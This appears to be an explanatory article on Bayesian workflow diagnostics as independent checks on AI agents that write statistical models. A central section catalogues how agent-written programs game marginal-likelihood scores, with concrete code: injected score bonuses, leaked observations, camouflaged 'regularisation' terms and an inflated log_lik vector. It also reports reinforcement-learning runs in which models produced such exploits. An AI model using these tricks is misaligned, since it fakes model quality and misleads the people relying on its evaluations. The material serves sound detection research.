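# Bayesian workflow diagnostics as independent checks on AI agents that build statistical models

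## AI agents that build statistical models, and the checks statisticians use

Bayesian workflow diagnostics are tests that statisticians run on a statistical model after fitting it to data. Some check the computation, some check the inference, and some compare the model with the data it is supposed to describe. Statisticians devised them to catch their own mistakes before publication. AI agents (usually language models that can run code) now write, fit and revise the same kind of model with little human help. Some of the resulting models are wrong, and some exploit the score used to rank them. The diagnostics may therefore also provide evidence about an agent's model that does not depend on the agent's own account of it.

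### A Bayesian model in ten coin flips

Take a coin that is either fair, with a probability of heads of 0.5, or loaded, with a probability of 0.8. Before the first flip both possibilities look equally likely, so each gets a probability of one half. That is the *prior*: what the model assumes about its unknown quantity, or *parameter*, before the data. Then the coin lands heads 8 times in 10 flips. A fair coin gives that result with probability 0.044, the loaded one with probability 0.302. These two numbers are the *likelihood*, the probability of the data under each value of the parameter. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

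| Coin | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| Loaded | 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0.87 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.173 | 1 |

The last column is the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis about the coin given the data. The column before it sums to 0.173, which is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the prior.

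Modellers often use the marginal likelihood as a score. For 8 heads in 10 flips, a rival model in which the coin is certainly fair scores only 0.044. Another rival, which treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, scores 1/11, or about 0.091. It includes the best-fitting coin, with a heads probability of 0.8, but still scores below the two-coin model because most of its prior probability is on coins that fit badly. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, calls this an automatic penalty for complexity and notes that it depends on the prior as well as on the model's flexibility.

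For such scores to be comparable, each model has to be *normalised*. Ten flips have eleven possible results, from no heads to ten, and the probabilities that a model gives them must add up to one. A higher figure for 8 heads has to come out of the figure for some other result. (Language models can learn to raise the figure without paying for it, a trick that Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, named likelihood hacking.)

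A *probabilistic program* is code that states a model of this kind and leaves the fitting to a general algorithm. Stan is one of the common languages, and PyMC, a Python library, is another. In Stan the model that allows any coin takes a few lines:

```
data { int heads; }
parameters { real<lower=0, upper=1> p; }
model {
  p ~ uniform(0, 1);         // prior
  heads ~ binomial(10, p);   // likelihood
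}
```

Such languages typically also let a program add an arbitrary number to its running log-likelihood. This has legitimate uses, but it means that a program can run and return numbers without corresponding to any joint distribution over parameters and data. Karwowski and colleagues describe these languages as closer to a convenient notation for Monte Carlo samplers than to an ideal language for Bayesian modelling.

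The total in the table is a sum of two terms because there are only two possible coins. For a continuous range of coins it becomes an integral, which has an exact answer in this case. Scientific models can have dozens or hundreds of parameters, and trying just ten values for each of twenty parameters takes 10^20 evaluations. So the software draws parameter values from the posterior instead, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The *sampler* moves from one set of parameter values to another so that, in the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. It needs only the product of prior and likelihood, so it works even when nobody can compute the total, called the marginal likelihood. Anyone who wants the marginal likelihood must estimate it separately. Because the sampler is only guaranteed to match the posterior in the long run, a finite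 run can miss half of the posterior and still return draws that look normal.

### The loop: propose, fit, criticise, revise

Attempts to automate the modelling itself are older than language models. In the Automatic Statistician, a system of 2013 and 2014 for regression and time series, human experts fixed a small grammar of components and a procedure for adding and multiplying them, and the program searched the combinations. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, dropped the requirement for a grammar and let a language model write the programs. They named their system BoxLM after Box's loop, the cycle of building and criticising models that Box and Hunter described in 1962. One round goes like this:

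1. A language model (a version of GPT-4 that can read plots) receives the dataset, a description of it, the best programs so far and some written feedback, and proposes several new PyMC programs.
2. PyMC fits each program with a sampler.
3. Ordinary code computes a score for each program, either the log marginal likelihood or an estimate of how well the program predicts data points left out of the fit. It also simulates data from the fitted model and records the mean and variance.
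4. A language model in the role of critic reads the programs, scores and statistics and writes feedback in plain English, which goes into the next round's prompt.

BoxLM performed about as well as the Automatic Statistician on six time series, and on more open-ended problems it found models about as good as those of human experts.

The systems since then differ mostly in how much of the loop they cover and in what they use to guide revision. *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025) covered only the first step. It showed on linear regression that a language model could choose the prior and the likelihood from a plain-language description. Several later systems score models by marginal likelihood. Domke's Large Language Bayes (2025) generates many candidate programs and averages over them with weights based on this score. ModelSMC, from *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk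 and colleagues, 2026), keeps a population of simulator programs, favours those with a high estimated marginal likelihood and has a language model rewrite them. Murphy's agent also weights its models by marginal likelihood, but it calls the language model only when a predictive check fails, and it also chooses the next experiment. *AutoStan* (2026) instead has an agent edit a Stan file with the aim of improving a predictive score.

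Other systems make statisticians' diagnostics part of the model-building process. *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (Sun, Gordon and Ge, 2026) describes a team of agents that fits models, interprets the diagnostics and records every modelling decision. RefineStat (Kanda and colleagues, 2026) uses diagnostics to decide when to resample a program. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) turns a plain-language description into a custom sampler, with validation before and after the code is written. *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues) splits the work between one agent that explores and criticises and another that writes Stan programs.

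Calculating the posterior is probably not the weakest point of AI agents that build statistical models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but with reasoning they come very close to the exact posterior where a formula for it exists. When they can also execute code, they handle posteriors that have no such formula, and they recognise without prompting that these need a numerical method. These results don't settle the harder question of whether the model itself is good, because a posterior can be computed correctly from a bad model.

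### The Bayesian workflow as a set of questions

Human modellers follow the same loop as AI agents, but more slowly. They explore the data, write a program, fit it, inspect the diagnostics, compare simulated data with real data and revise. Farhang and colleagues estimate that one pass takes a statistician days to weeks. Gelman and colleagues set out this routine in 2020 as the *Bayesian workflow*, and a book of that name has followed. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) traces posterior predictive checks to a 1996 paper, simulation-based calibration to 2018 and the current form of the R-hat statistic to 2021. For judging someone else's model, these checks can be grouped by the question each one helps to answer.

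| Question | Check | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Did the computation work? | Sampler diagnostics: R-hat, effective sample size, divergences | Separate runs of the sampler with one another; also signs of numerical trouble within a run |
| Is the inference consistent with the model's assumptions? | Simulation-based calibration (SBC) | Posteriors fitted to simulated data with the known parameters behind those data |
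| Does the model match the data? | Posterior predictive checks (PPCs) and held-out scores | Real data with data simulated from the fitted model; predictions with data kept out of the fit |

*R-hat* is close to 1 when several runs of the sampler from different starting points agree. *Effective sample size* estimates how many independent draws would be as informative as the sampler's correlated draws. *Divergences* are numerical breakdowns that tend to occur where the sampler cannot accurately follow the posterior's shape. These diagnostics assess how well the sampler ran on a given program, but not whether the program specifies an appropriate model.

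In the coin example, SBC would use a *simulator* to pick a probability of heads from the prior, flip a virtual coin ten times with that probability, and pass the result to the fitting code. Over a thousand repetitions, posterior intervals should contain the true value as often as their stated probabilities imply, so 90% intervals should contain it about 90% of the time. If they contain it only 60% of the time, there is an error somewhere between the stated model and the computed posterior. SBC uses only simulated data, so it cannot show that a model suits the real data.

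PPCs and held-out scores use the real data. Suppose someone flips the coin 100 times and gets 80 heads in a row followed by 20 tails. The Stan program above, with 100 in place of 10, fits this without warnings. R-hat and SBC will be fine, and the posterior will settle near 0.8. But data simulated from the fitted model switch between heads and tails about thirty times per hundred flips, and the real sequence switched once. A PPC on the number of switches exposes the problem, but a PPC on the number of heads misses it because the model predicts about 80 heads. The problems a PPC can find depend on its *test statistic*, the summary of the data that the check compares.

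Working statisticians routinely combine these checks. One commenter on Bob's post *Alchemize*, published on a statistics blog in May 2026, describes the usual order. Once a model looks reasonable and compiles, the commenter simulates fake data to see whether the fit recovers the true parameter values, and perhaps runs SBC. In a real application, the commenter also checks the fit to the data and watches for convergence problems. The post itself is about handing such tasks to language models. Bob considers the unreliability of MCMC the biggest obstacle to using Bayesian models in practice, and sees promise in having "the bots go through the workflow".

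### World models in AI safety proposals

Most of the models above describe things like enzymes and radon levels in individual houses, and an error in them wastes some of a research group's time. Errors would be more serious in a group of related proposals that would base claims about the safety of powerful AI on an explicit model of the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does. The guarantee holds only with respect to the world model, so even a correct proof doesn't protect against a hazard the model omits. The paper therefore requires the world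 model to cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built its Safeguarded AI programme on this idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) expected AI "copilots" to help write the world models under the supervision of human experts, and listed conjecturing models from data alone as a task for machine learning. The document requires teams of humans to audit the models, because they are the root of trust for the whole certificate. It also calls for run-time monitoring of whether incoming data remain consistent with the model, which resembles a predictive check. The second version of *Safeguarded AI*, written by Ammann in May 2026, cancels the machine-learning strand and makes cybersecurity the first area of application, but keeps human auditing and run-time monitoring.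 Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people then have to understand carefully. Scientific modelling remains on the list of applications, so checking AI-written models of uncertain systems is still part of the programme, though a lower priority than before.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Bayesian version of the idea, a system called Scientist AI that would have no goals of its own. One component, again a world model, generates theories that explain the data. A second answers questions by averaging over those theories in proportion to their posterior probability, with a prior that favours short theories. The system could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm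 and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts disaster, averaging includes that prediction in the estimate. But the average covers only the theories that the system can express and find. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the inference methods they have in mind had so far worked only on short theories in particular domains.

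In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They measure safety against the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth, and the posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification (assumptions that do not match how the data arose), too little data or a bad prior. Whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is, they write, a "separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They also warn that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior itself points towards harm.

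Statisticians have worked on a small-scale version of that separate question for decades, so their tests are worth examining closely. The tests don't fit the Scientist AI perfectly, because it would approximate its posterior with a neural network over statements in natural language, rather than by running a sampler on a short Stan program. For now, they apply most directly to programs like those that BoxLM and its successors write. These programs are also the easiest place to find out whether the tests still work when an AI builds the model.

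### What makes a check independent

A check on a model-building agent is *independent* when its evidence does not depend on the agent's account of its work or on code, data or thresholds that the agent controls. A report that ends "all R-hat values below 1.01" is not independent evidence, because it is the agent's own account. A calibration script that the agent wrote may contain the same misunderstanding as the model, or may test a slightly different model. Held-out data give no independent evidence if the agent has already read them, and a threshold means little if the agent can relax it after a failure.

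Checks can be more or less independent of the agent, even within one system. Murphy uses the language model only to propose new candidates, and fixed code computes the predictive check that triggers a proposal. In BoxLM, fixed code also computes the scores and statistics, but a language model interprets them. A score can lack full independence even when a trusted party computes it on fresh data. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, a trusted mechanism ran every evaluation, but it obtained the score by running an untrusted program that supplied its own likelihood. Any test has to run the agent's model in some way, so independence depends on whether the verdict rests on a number that the model's own code can set at will.

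Bayesian workflow diagnostics assume that a statistician who simulates data to check a fit wants to know if it fails, and so has no motive to pick a test statistic that the model is bound to pass or to rerun the sampler until R-hat looks acceptable. *Calibration, Not Compilation* turns these diagnostics, which were designed for a human reader, into automatic checks that guide a language model's repairs. This removes the assumption, because an agent rewarded for passing a test has a reason to pass it whether or not its model is any good.

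## How an agent's model can be wrong or can game its score

Most bad statistical models are honest mistakes. The modeller picks a standard distribution that the data turn out not to follow, and nothing in the code looks odd. A *degenerate* model runs and returns numbers but has learned little or nothing from the data, such as a program that fixes the probability of heads at 0.5 and then "fits" a thousand flips. A *gamed* model gets a high score without having the quality that the score is meant to measure.

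These categories overlap, and you often can't tell from the code alone which one applies. A careless merge that duplicates every row of a table causes the same double counting and the same wrong posterior as a deliberate exploit. A model is gamed if it came about because something selected or rewarded it for its score. A check usually has only the program and the data, so it can find the error but can't tell how it arose.

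### Six example programs

In the pseudocode below, a `~` line for a parameter defines its prior. A `~` line for data adds the log probability of those data to the log score, which is a running total. A `score +=` line adds a number to that score directly.

**Wrong distribution**

```
rate ~ exponential(mean = 5)
for each day i:
    calls[i] ~ poisson(rate)
```

A Poisson distribution has a single parameter, and its variance always equals its mean. Suppose a helpline gets an average of 5 calls a day, with a variance of 20. Statisticians call such counts over-dispersed. Under the Poisson model, the probability of a day without calls is about 0.7%. Under a negative binomial model, which has a second parameter for the extra spread, it is about 10%. The Poisson model also understates the uncertainty in the average rate, with posterior intervals about half as wide as they should be.

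A Poisson distribution is a sensible first choice for counts, but it is wrong when the counts vary much more than it allows. Replacing it with a negative binomial changes about one word of code. *Calibration, Not Compilation* calls such errors code-invisible, meaning that a competent programmer with a neutral description of the task couldn't find them without seeing the data. A noise level hard-coded at 0.05, by contrast, would be code-visible. Of the runnable programs that language models wrote from scratch for that paper, 15–47% were misspecified.

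**Poorly explored posterior**

```
mu  ~ normal(0, 5)
tau ~ half_normal(5)
for each school j:
    theta[j] ~ normal(mu, tau)
    y[j]     ~ normal(theta[j], 10)
```

Here `theta[j]` is the true effect of a coaching programme in school j, `mu` is the average effect and `tau` measures how much schools differ. The model is sound, but the shape of its region of plausible values makes it hard to sample. When `tau` is close to zero, every `theta[j]` must be close to `mu`, so the region narrows to a thin neck, and it widens like a funnel as `tau` grows. A sampler whose steps suit the wide part tends not to enter the neck, so its draws under-represent the possibility that the schools hardly differ.

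The usual repair rewrites the program without changing the model. It draws `z[j] ~ normal(0, 1)` and sets `theta[j] = mu + tau * z[j]`, which statisticians call the non-centred version. Whether the original, centred version causes trouble depends on the data, so this error also can't be detected from the code alone. In an *AutoStan* run with eight observations in each of 20 groups, the agent's initial centred program predicted slightly better than the non-centred one (a loss of 1.4999 against 1.5014).

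**Double counting**

```
mu ~ normal(0, 1)
y  ~ normal(mu, 0.1)
y  ~ normal(mu, 0.1)     // the same y again
```

The program treats one measurement as two independent ones that agree, so the posterior is too confident. In the earlier coin example, 8 heads in 10 flips gave the loaded coin a probability of 0.87. Counting those flips twice raises the probability to 0.98.

**Constant bonus**

```
p ~ uniform(0, 1)
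for each flip i:
    flip[i] ~ bernoulli(p)
score += 10
```

A Bernoulli distribution describes a single coin flip with probability `p` of heads. Every value of `p` gets the same ten extra points, so the bonus cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. The bonus therefore leaves the posterior exactly right and makes only the marginal likelihood wrong.

In PyMC the last line would use `pm.Potential`. According to the PyMC documentation, this adds "an arbitrary term to the model log-probability", and such terms affect sampling but not forward simulation. Data simulated from the program therefore come from the model without the bonus. The equivalents are `target +=` in Stan and `numpyro.factor` in NumPyro. Murphy's agent computes marginal likelihoods for NumPyro programs that a language model writes, so this way of gaming the score isn't limited to PyMC.

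**Parameter bonus**

```
p ~ uniform(0, 1)
for each flip i:
    flip[i] ~ bernoulli(p)
score += -log(p + 0.000001) - log(1 - p + 0.000001)
```

This bonus depends on `p`, so it distorts the posterior as well as the score. It is smallest for a fair coin, at about 1.4, and rises to nearly 14 for a coin that always lands the same way.

**Leaked observation**

```
k ~ half_normal(2)
for each flip i:
    p[i] = inverse_logit(logit(flip[i]) / k)
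    flip[i] ~ bernoulli(p[i])
```

The logit function sends 0 to minus infinity and 1 to plus infinity. Dividing by `k` changes neither, so `p[i]` equals `flip[i]`, and the program is using each flip to predict itself. Every `k` gives the same predictions, so the posterior for `k` equals its prior, and the program is degenerate as well as gamed. Analysts accidentally create milder leaks when they include a predictor computed from the outcome.

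### When a program's probabilities do not add up to one

Fix everything a program receives apart from the observations, such as the sample size and any predictors. For each dataset y that could have turned up, the program reports a marginal likelihood, Z(y). Add these up over all possible datasets, or integrate if the data are continuous, and call the total M. Karwowski and colleagues define a program as likelihood hacking if, for at least one setting of the fixed inputs,

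M = ∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1.

One bad setting is enough because training can steer a language model towards it. The definition doesn't depend on intent, and M depends only on the program, not on the observed dataset. The definition also covers totals below one, which lower a program's score. The wrong-distribution and poorly-explored programs both have M = 1, so neither is likelihood hacking.

The damage to the score is easy to write down. If M is finite and above zero, dividing Z(y) by M gives a proper distribution, q(y), and so

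log Z(y) = log M + log q(y).

The second term, averaged over fresh data, is highest when q matches the process that generates the data. When M = 1 it is the only term, and Karwowski and colleagues use this to show that maximising the average score brings the model as close as possible to the true distribution. Once M can vary, raising log M by one *nat* increases the score as much as improving prediction by one nat. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.72.) Log M can increase without limit, unlike prediction.

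**A constant bonus** of c multiplies every Z(y) by e^c, so the total becomes e^c. Ten points give a total of about 22,000.

**A parameter bonus** g(θ) multiplies each term in the average over the prior by e^g(θ). For any single value of θ, the probabilities of all possible datasets still add up to one, so summing the average over all datasets leaves the prior average of e^g(θ). For the program above, that is about 27.6. If it were exactly one, the total would still be correct and the bonus would amount to a change of prior, which is one of the legitimate uses of these constructs.

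**Double counting** squares the density of the observation. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the squared density integrates to

1 / (2σ√π),

which is about 2.8 at σ = 0.1. Ten such observations, each scored twice, give a total of about 32,000. But the formula falls below one as soon as σ exceeds about 0.28, and σ depends on the units. An error of 10 centimetres is 0.1 in metres, where double counting can pay. In centimetres it is 10, the total is 0.028, and the same trick is expensive. With discrete data it never pays, because every probability is at most one and squaring it can't make it bigger.

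**A leaked observation** has a different signature. Three binary observations have eight possible datasets, and the idealised program gives each of them probability one, so the probabilities sum to 8. Dividing by 8 leaves a model that gives each dataset probability 1/8, which is the same as a coin fixed at 0.5. The program's whole advantage over that model is inflation of log 8, or about 2.1 nats.

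The table applies the tricks to three coin flips. The honest program has a uniform prior on `p`, and log scores are in brackets.

| Program | Three heads | Two heads, then tails | Total over all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 (−1.39) | 0.083 (−2.48) | 1 |
| Coin fixed at 0.5 | 0.125 (−2.08) | 0.125 (−2.08) | 1 |
| Double counting | 0.143 (−1.95) | 0.0095 (−4.65) | 0.34 |
| Constant bonus of 10 | 5,507 (8.61) | 1,836 (7.52) | 22,026 |
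| Parameter bonus | 12.3 (2.51) | 0.50 (−0.69) | 27.6 |
| Leaked observation | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 8 |

For binary data, a log score above zero proves that a program isn't normalised, because no probability exceeds one. But an unnormalised program doesn't always score above zero. The leaking program never does, and the program with the parameter bonus doesn't on two heads followed by tails. On that data, it scores 1.8 nats higher than the honest program, although its underlying model q is 1.5 nats worse.

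With continuous data, a positive log score no longer shows that a program is invalid, because a density can exceed 1. A Gaussian with σ = 0.1, for example, has a peak density of about 4. Leaking the observed data into the model can also cause a far larger error than with discrete data. If a program centres a Gaussian on the observation it scores, it gives every real number the same density, so the total over all possible observations is infinite instead of 1.

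The fixed coin is degenerate and perfectly normalised, yet it beats the honest program on six of the eight datasets. Its average score is lower (−2.08 against −1.94 when all values of `p` are equally likely), but a model that has learned nothing can easily score higher on a single small dataset.

### Gaming that the definition does not cover

An agent that has seen the data can write them into the program. Suppose the three flips were heads, heads, tails, and the program gives the first two probability one of landing heads and the third probability zero. Its probabilities add up to one, because every other dataset gets zero, and its log score is a perfect 0. This is extreme overfitting, not likelihood hacking, and fresh data would reveal it immediately.

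Milder versions occur in ordinary use. In one *AutoStan* run, the agent improved its score slightly by tightening its priors after looking at the training data. In another, it fixed the spread of the outliers at 10 on the same basis. Both choices use the data to set the assumptions and again to fit the model, which is a mild form of double counting. *AutoStan* accepts this where prediction is the goal, because the result is still scored on separate test data.

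The test data also become less reliable with reuse, though, because the agent sees its test score after every revision and keeps whatever improves it. On one synthetic dataset, its best model slightly beat the true data-generating process (a loss of 1.401 against 1.404), which can only be luck or adaptation to that test set. On another, it settled on a bent line that the true process did not contain. The effect is probably too small to matter here, but it shows that an agent can end up fitting its model to the test set without any intent to cheat or any odd code.

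An agent could also fake its score through the *AutoStan* interface. The agent cannot read the test file, but the evaluation script passes the test outcomes to the agent's Stan program and computes the score from a vector called `log_lik` that the program returns. *AutoStan* argues that over- or under-confident predictions cannot game this score, which is right so long as `log_lik` contains log densities from a normalised model. A program could instead improve its score by filling the vector with values in the hundreds. The reported losses show no sign of this, since on the synthetic datasets none was more than 0.003 below that of the true process.

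### Training a language model on the marginal likelihood

Karwowski and colleagues presented the most direct evidence so far at a conference on uncertainty in AI in August 2026. They took Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning to write PyMC programs for coin flips. Each round, or step, went as follows:

1. For each of five prompts, the experimenters drew a probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 and flipped a virtual coin three times.
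2. The language model wrote 160 programs per prompt, 800 in all.
3. A standard algorithm (sequential Monte Carlo, with 500 sampled parameter values) estimated each program's log marginal likelihood on the three flips. That number was the reward, capped at +20. Programs that failed to run had no influence on training.
4. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compared each reward with the average for the same prompt and made above-average programs more likely in future.

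The honest program in the table exactly matches how the experimenters generated the flips, so no normalised program written without seeing the data can average a reward above −1.94. The limit rises to 0 for a normalised program written after seeing the data. A reward of +20 corresponds to a reported probability of about 485 million.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
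| Programs using `pm.Potential` | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a positive reward | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the +20 cap | 5 | 12 |

Every five steps, Karwowski and colleagues also estimated the total M for five to ten programs by running each one on all eight possible datasets. They flagged a program if log M was more than 0.05 away from zero. The first check, at step 5, flagged one of eight programs in each run. The highest failure rates in any check were 12.5% and 20%, but with samples this small, 12.5% can mean a single program.

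A positive reward would prove likelihood hacking here if the reward were computed exactly, but it is an estimate. A follow-up audit of 108 positive-reward programs (the 106 in the table and two from interrupted final steps) found numerical evidence of hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22. Every program with a reward above 3 contained an injected score term.

In the published abstract, Karwowski and colleagues write that training drove violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline". For that baseline, a rule-based classifier flagged 0.79% of 1,400 programs written by seven untrained models. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs that used `pm.Potential` during training. The model that was trained isn't among the seven, the baseline includes programs that failed to run, and using `pm.Potential` isn't in itself an exploit. The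 prompt in the training runs also listed `pm.Potential` among the allowed constructs, so the model didn't have to discover it.

The timing of the catalogued exploits supports the same conclusion. One dates from step 0, before training had changed the model, and three more from step 1 or 2 of the same run, so Qwen3-4B evidently produced such programs occasionally from the start. The experiment establishes that a marginal-likelihood reward gives such programs high rewards when they appear, which allows training to reinforce them. It is weaker evidence that training had already made them much more common.

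### The exploits in the training runs

Karwowski and colleagues catalogue ten patterns, all built on `pm.Potential`. Most are variations on the constant bonus or the parameter bonus. Some of the clearest are these:

| Added term | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A constant of about 9.2 | Multiplies every probability by about 10,000 | +8.39 |
| log(d + 1), where d is the number of flips | A constant of about 1.4 for three flips | −0.51 |
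| −10 log(p), labelled "bias_prior" | Pays for coins that rarely land heads | +20 (cap) |
| +10 if p is near 0.5, −1,000 otherwise | Pushes the fit onto an almost fair coin | +5.36 |
| −log(p) − log(1 − p) | Pays for coins that nearly always land the same way | +11.08 |

The last of these is the parameter bonus from the example programs, which appeared independently in three programs across the two runs. With a uniform prior, it can't give a reward above about 2.5 on three flips, so the program with a reward of 11.08 presumably had a prior that favoured extreme coins. Looking for positive rewards isn't enough to detect the bonus, because the program that scored −0.51 received it too, and a program that wasn't gaming the score could have had the same result.

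Leaks and double counting also appeared, though double counting had little effect on scores because it can't raise a score on binary data. In one program that hit the cap, the second scoring of the data used a uniform distribution, which added exactly zero, and all of the gain came from a −10 log(p) term next to it.

Several terms had names that sounded legitimate. One program added −10 log(|p − 0.5|) under the label "regularisation". In ordinary statistics, regularisation pulls estimates towards simple values, using a prior that must disfavour some values in order to favour others. This term instead adds at least 6.9 nats for every possible coin, which multiplies the total by at least 1,000. Karwowski and colleagues describe such labels as camouflage. That fairly describes their effect on a reader, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model used the name to hide something or because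 code of this kind often carries it.

Another PyMC run, on linear regression, produced a case that many human reviewers would miss. The program adds log(sigma) − 1 to the score, where sigma is the size of the residual errors, with a comment about improving identifiability. By the rule for parameter bonuses, the total is the prior average of sigma divided by e. The program gives sigma a half-Cauchy prior, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite. The total is therefore infinite, even though the score for any given dataset is finite and unremarkable.

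### How far the evidence reaches

Two short runs of a small model on three coin flips provide limited evidence about agents that use much larger models on real data. Exploits also stayed rare. About 0.3% of valid programs received positive rewards, and in a wider set of six runs without any safety check, an exact audit flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs.

In a longer experiment with a larger model, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps to write Stan programs for linear regression. The reward was the log marginal likelihood with a held-out point included, minus the log marginal likelihood without it. A constant bonus added once per program therefore cancels out, but the model found other exploits. The reported exploit with the highest reward adds the sum of the squared errors to the score, so worse predictions increase the reward. It received about 1,842, compared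 with an average of −2.86.

Yet the model didn't learn to use these exploits. The share of prompt groups containing at least one exploit rose slightly over the run, but the confidence interval for the trend included zero. Meanwhile, the variety of outputs fell until only about 5% of the programs were distinct, and most of them were correct programs with ordinary scores. Karwowski and colleagues attribute the failure to this loss of variety and expect that better training methods could help the model learn the exploits, which is plausible but untested. The prompts also make this experiment harder to interpret, because one of them included, as a "compact high-score pattern", a program that scores the same data twice.

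The agents in use that these papers describe, such as BoxLM and *AutoStan*, don't train their language models on the score. They generate programs and keep the best. This avoids using reinforcement learning to train the language model to game the score, but selection can still favor a program whose score is impossible. If 0.3% of programs have an impossible score, a search that generates 1,000 of them has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, and one is enough because ranking by marginal likelihood will put it first. The 0.3% comes from runs whose prompt offered the construct, so the rate elsewhere may well be lower.

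## Sampler diagnostics, which test whether the computation worked

After fitting a model, an agent has only a few thousand draws of the parameters to represent the posterior, and it computes every average, interval and prediction in its report from them. But Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that the behaviour of MCMC algorithms over a finite run "can be almost arbitrarily bad". Sampler diagnostics check for signs of such behaviour.

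### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves

Stan, PyMC and NumPyro all use a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) by default. HMC treats a set of parameter values as the position of a particle on a landscape. The height of the landscape is minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so plausible values lie in the valleys. One iteration goes like this:

1. The sampler gives the particle a push in a random direction.
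2. It follows the particle's path in small steps, known as leapfrog steps. Each one updates the momentum by half a step using the slope of the landscape, moves the position by a full step, and updates the momentum by another half step.
3. It compares the particle's total energy (height plus energy of motion) at the end of the path with the total at the start. If the energy has risen by ΔH, the sampler accepts the new position with probability e^(−ΔH). If it has fallen, the sampler always accepts. After a rejection, the particle stays where it was.

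On an exact path the total energy never changes, so the sampler would accept every proposal. Rejections happen because the sampler takes finite steps, which only approximate that path. The software chooses one step size during a warm-up phase and then uses it everywhere. Stan aims for an acceptance rate of about 80%. The No-U-Turn criterion ends each path when it starts to double back. A run from one starting point is a *chain*, and analysts usually run at least four.

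### R-hat and effective sample size

R-hat measures whether the chains agree. Suppose there are m chains with n draws each. W is the average variance within a chain, and B is n times the variance of the m chain means. Then

R-hat = √( [ (n − 1)/n × W + B/n ] / W ).

For long chains, R-hat is close to √(1 + v/W), where v is the variance of the chain means and W is the average variance within chains, so it approaches 1 as the means get closer together.

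The version of R-hat that Vehtari and colleagues recommend makes three changes to the raw formula. It splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that drift within a chain shows up as a difference between them. It replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws, converted to a normal scale, because the raw formula breaks down for distributions with infinite variance. It also repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median and reports the larger of the two results, which catches a chain with the right centre but the wrong spread. In a simulation where one of four chains had a third of the others' variance, the older R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions, while the new version detected the problem.

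They also tightened the threshold from 1.1 to 1.01. If three chains average 0 and a fourth averages 0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1, R-hat is about 1.03, which fails the new threshold but easily passes the old one. The new threshold lets the fourth chain differ from the rest by only about 0.3 standard deviations, down from almost 1.

Chains can agree and still contain too little information, because each draw resembles the one before it. Effective sample size (ESS) corrects for this:

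ESS = mn / (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations at lags 1, 2, 3, …).

If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically, 4,000 draws give about as much information as 210 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 400, or 50 for each half of four chains, because R-hat itself is too noisy to rely on below that. They distinguish *bulk* ESS, which covers the middle of the distribution, from *tail* ESS, which covers the 5% and 95% quantiles. Samplers often do worse in the tails, which determine where reported intervals end.

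### Divergences and the energy diagnostic

Two more diagnostics use information that only HMC produces. The software records a *divergence* when the energy error along a path exceeds a set limit. Leapfrog errors normally stay small even on long paths, but where the posterior curves too sharply for the step size, the energy of the simulated path grows towards infinity, as Betancourt (2017) explains in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. This makes the failure easy to detect, and its location often indicates which part of the posterior the sampler can't enter.

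The energy diagnostic, E-BFMI (energy Bayesian fraction of missing information), comes from Betancourt's *Diagnosing Suboptimal Cotangent Disintegrations in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016). Because a path conserves energy, only the random pushes can carry the particle to a different energy level. If E₁, E₂, … are the energies at successive iterations and Ē is their average,

E-BFMI = Σ(Eₙ − Eₙ₋₁)² / Σ(Eₙ − Ē)².

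A low value means that each push changes the energy only slightly compared with the range the sampler has to cover, so the chain may take a very long time to reach the tails. The 0.3 threshold comes from experience, and Betancourt says it needs more theoretical work.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Usual requirement |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Chains differ in location or spread | Below 1.01, with at least four chains |
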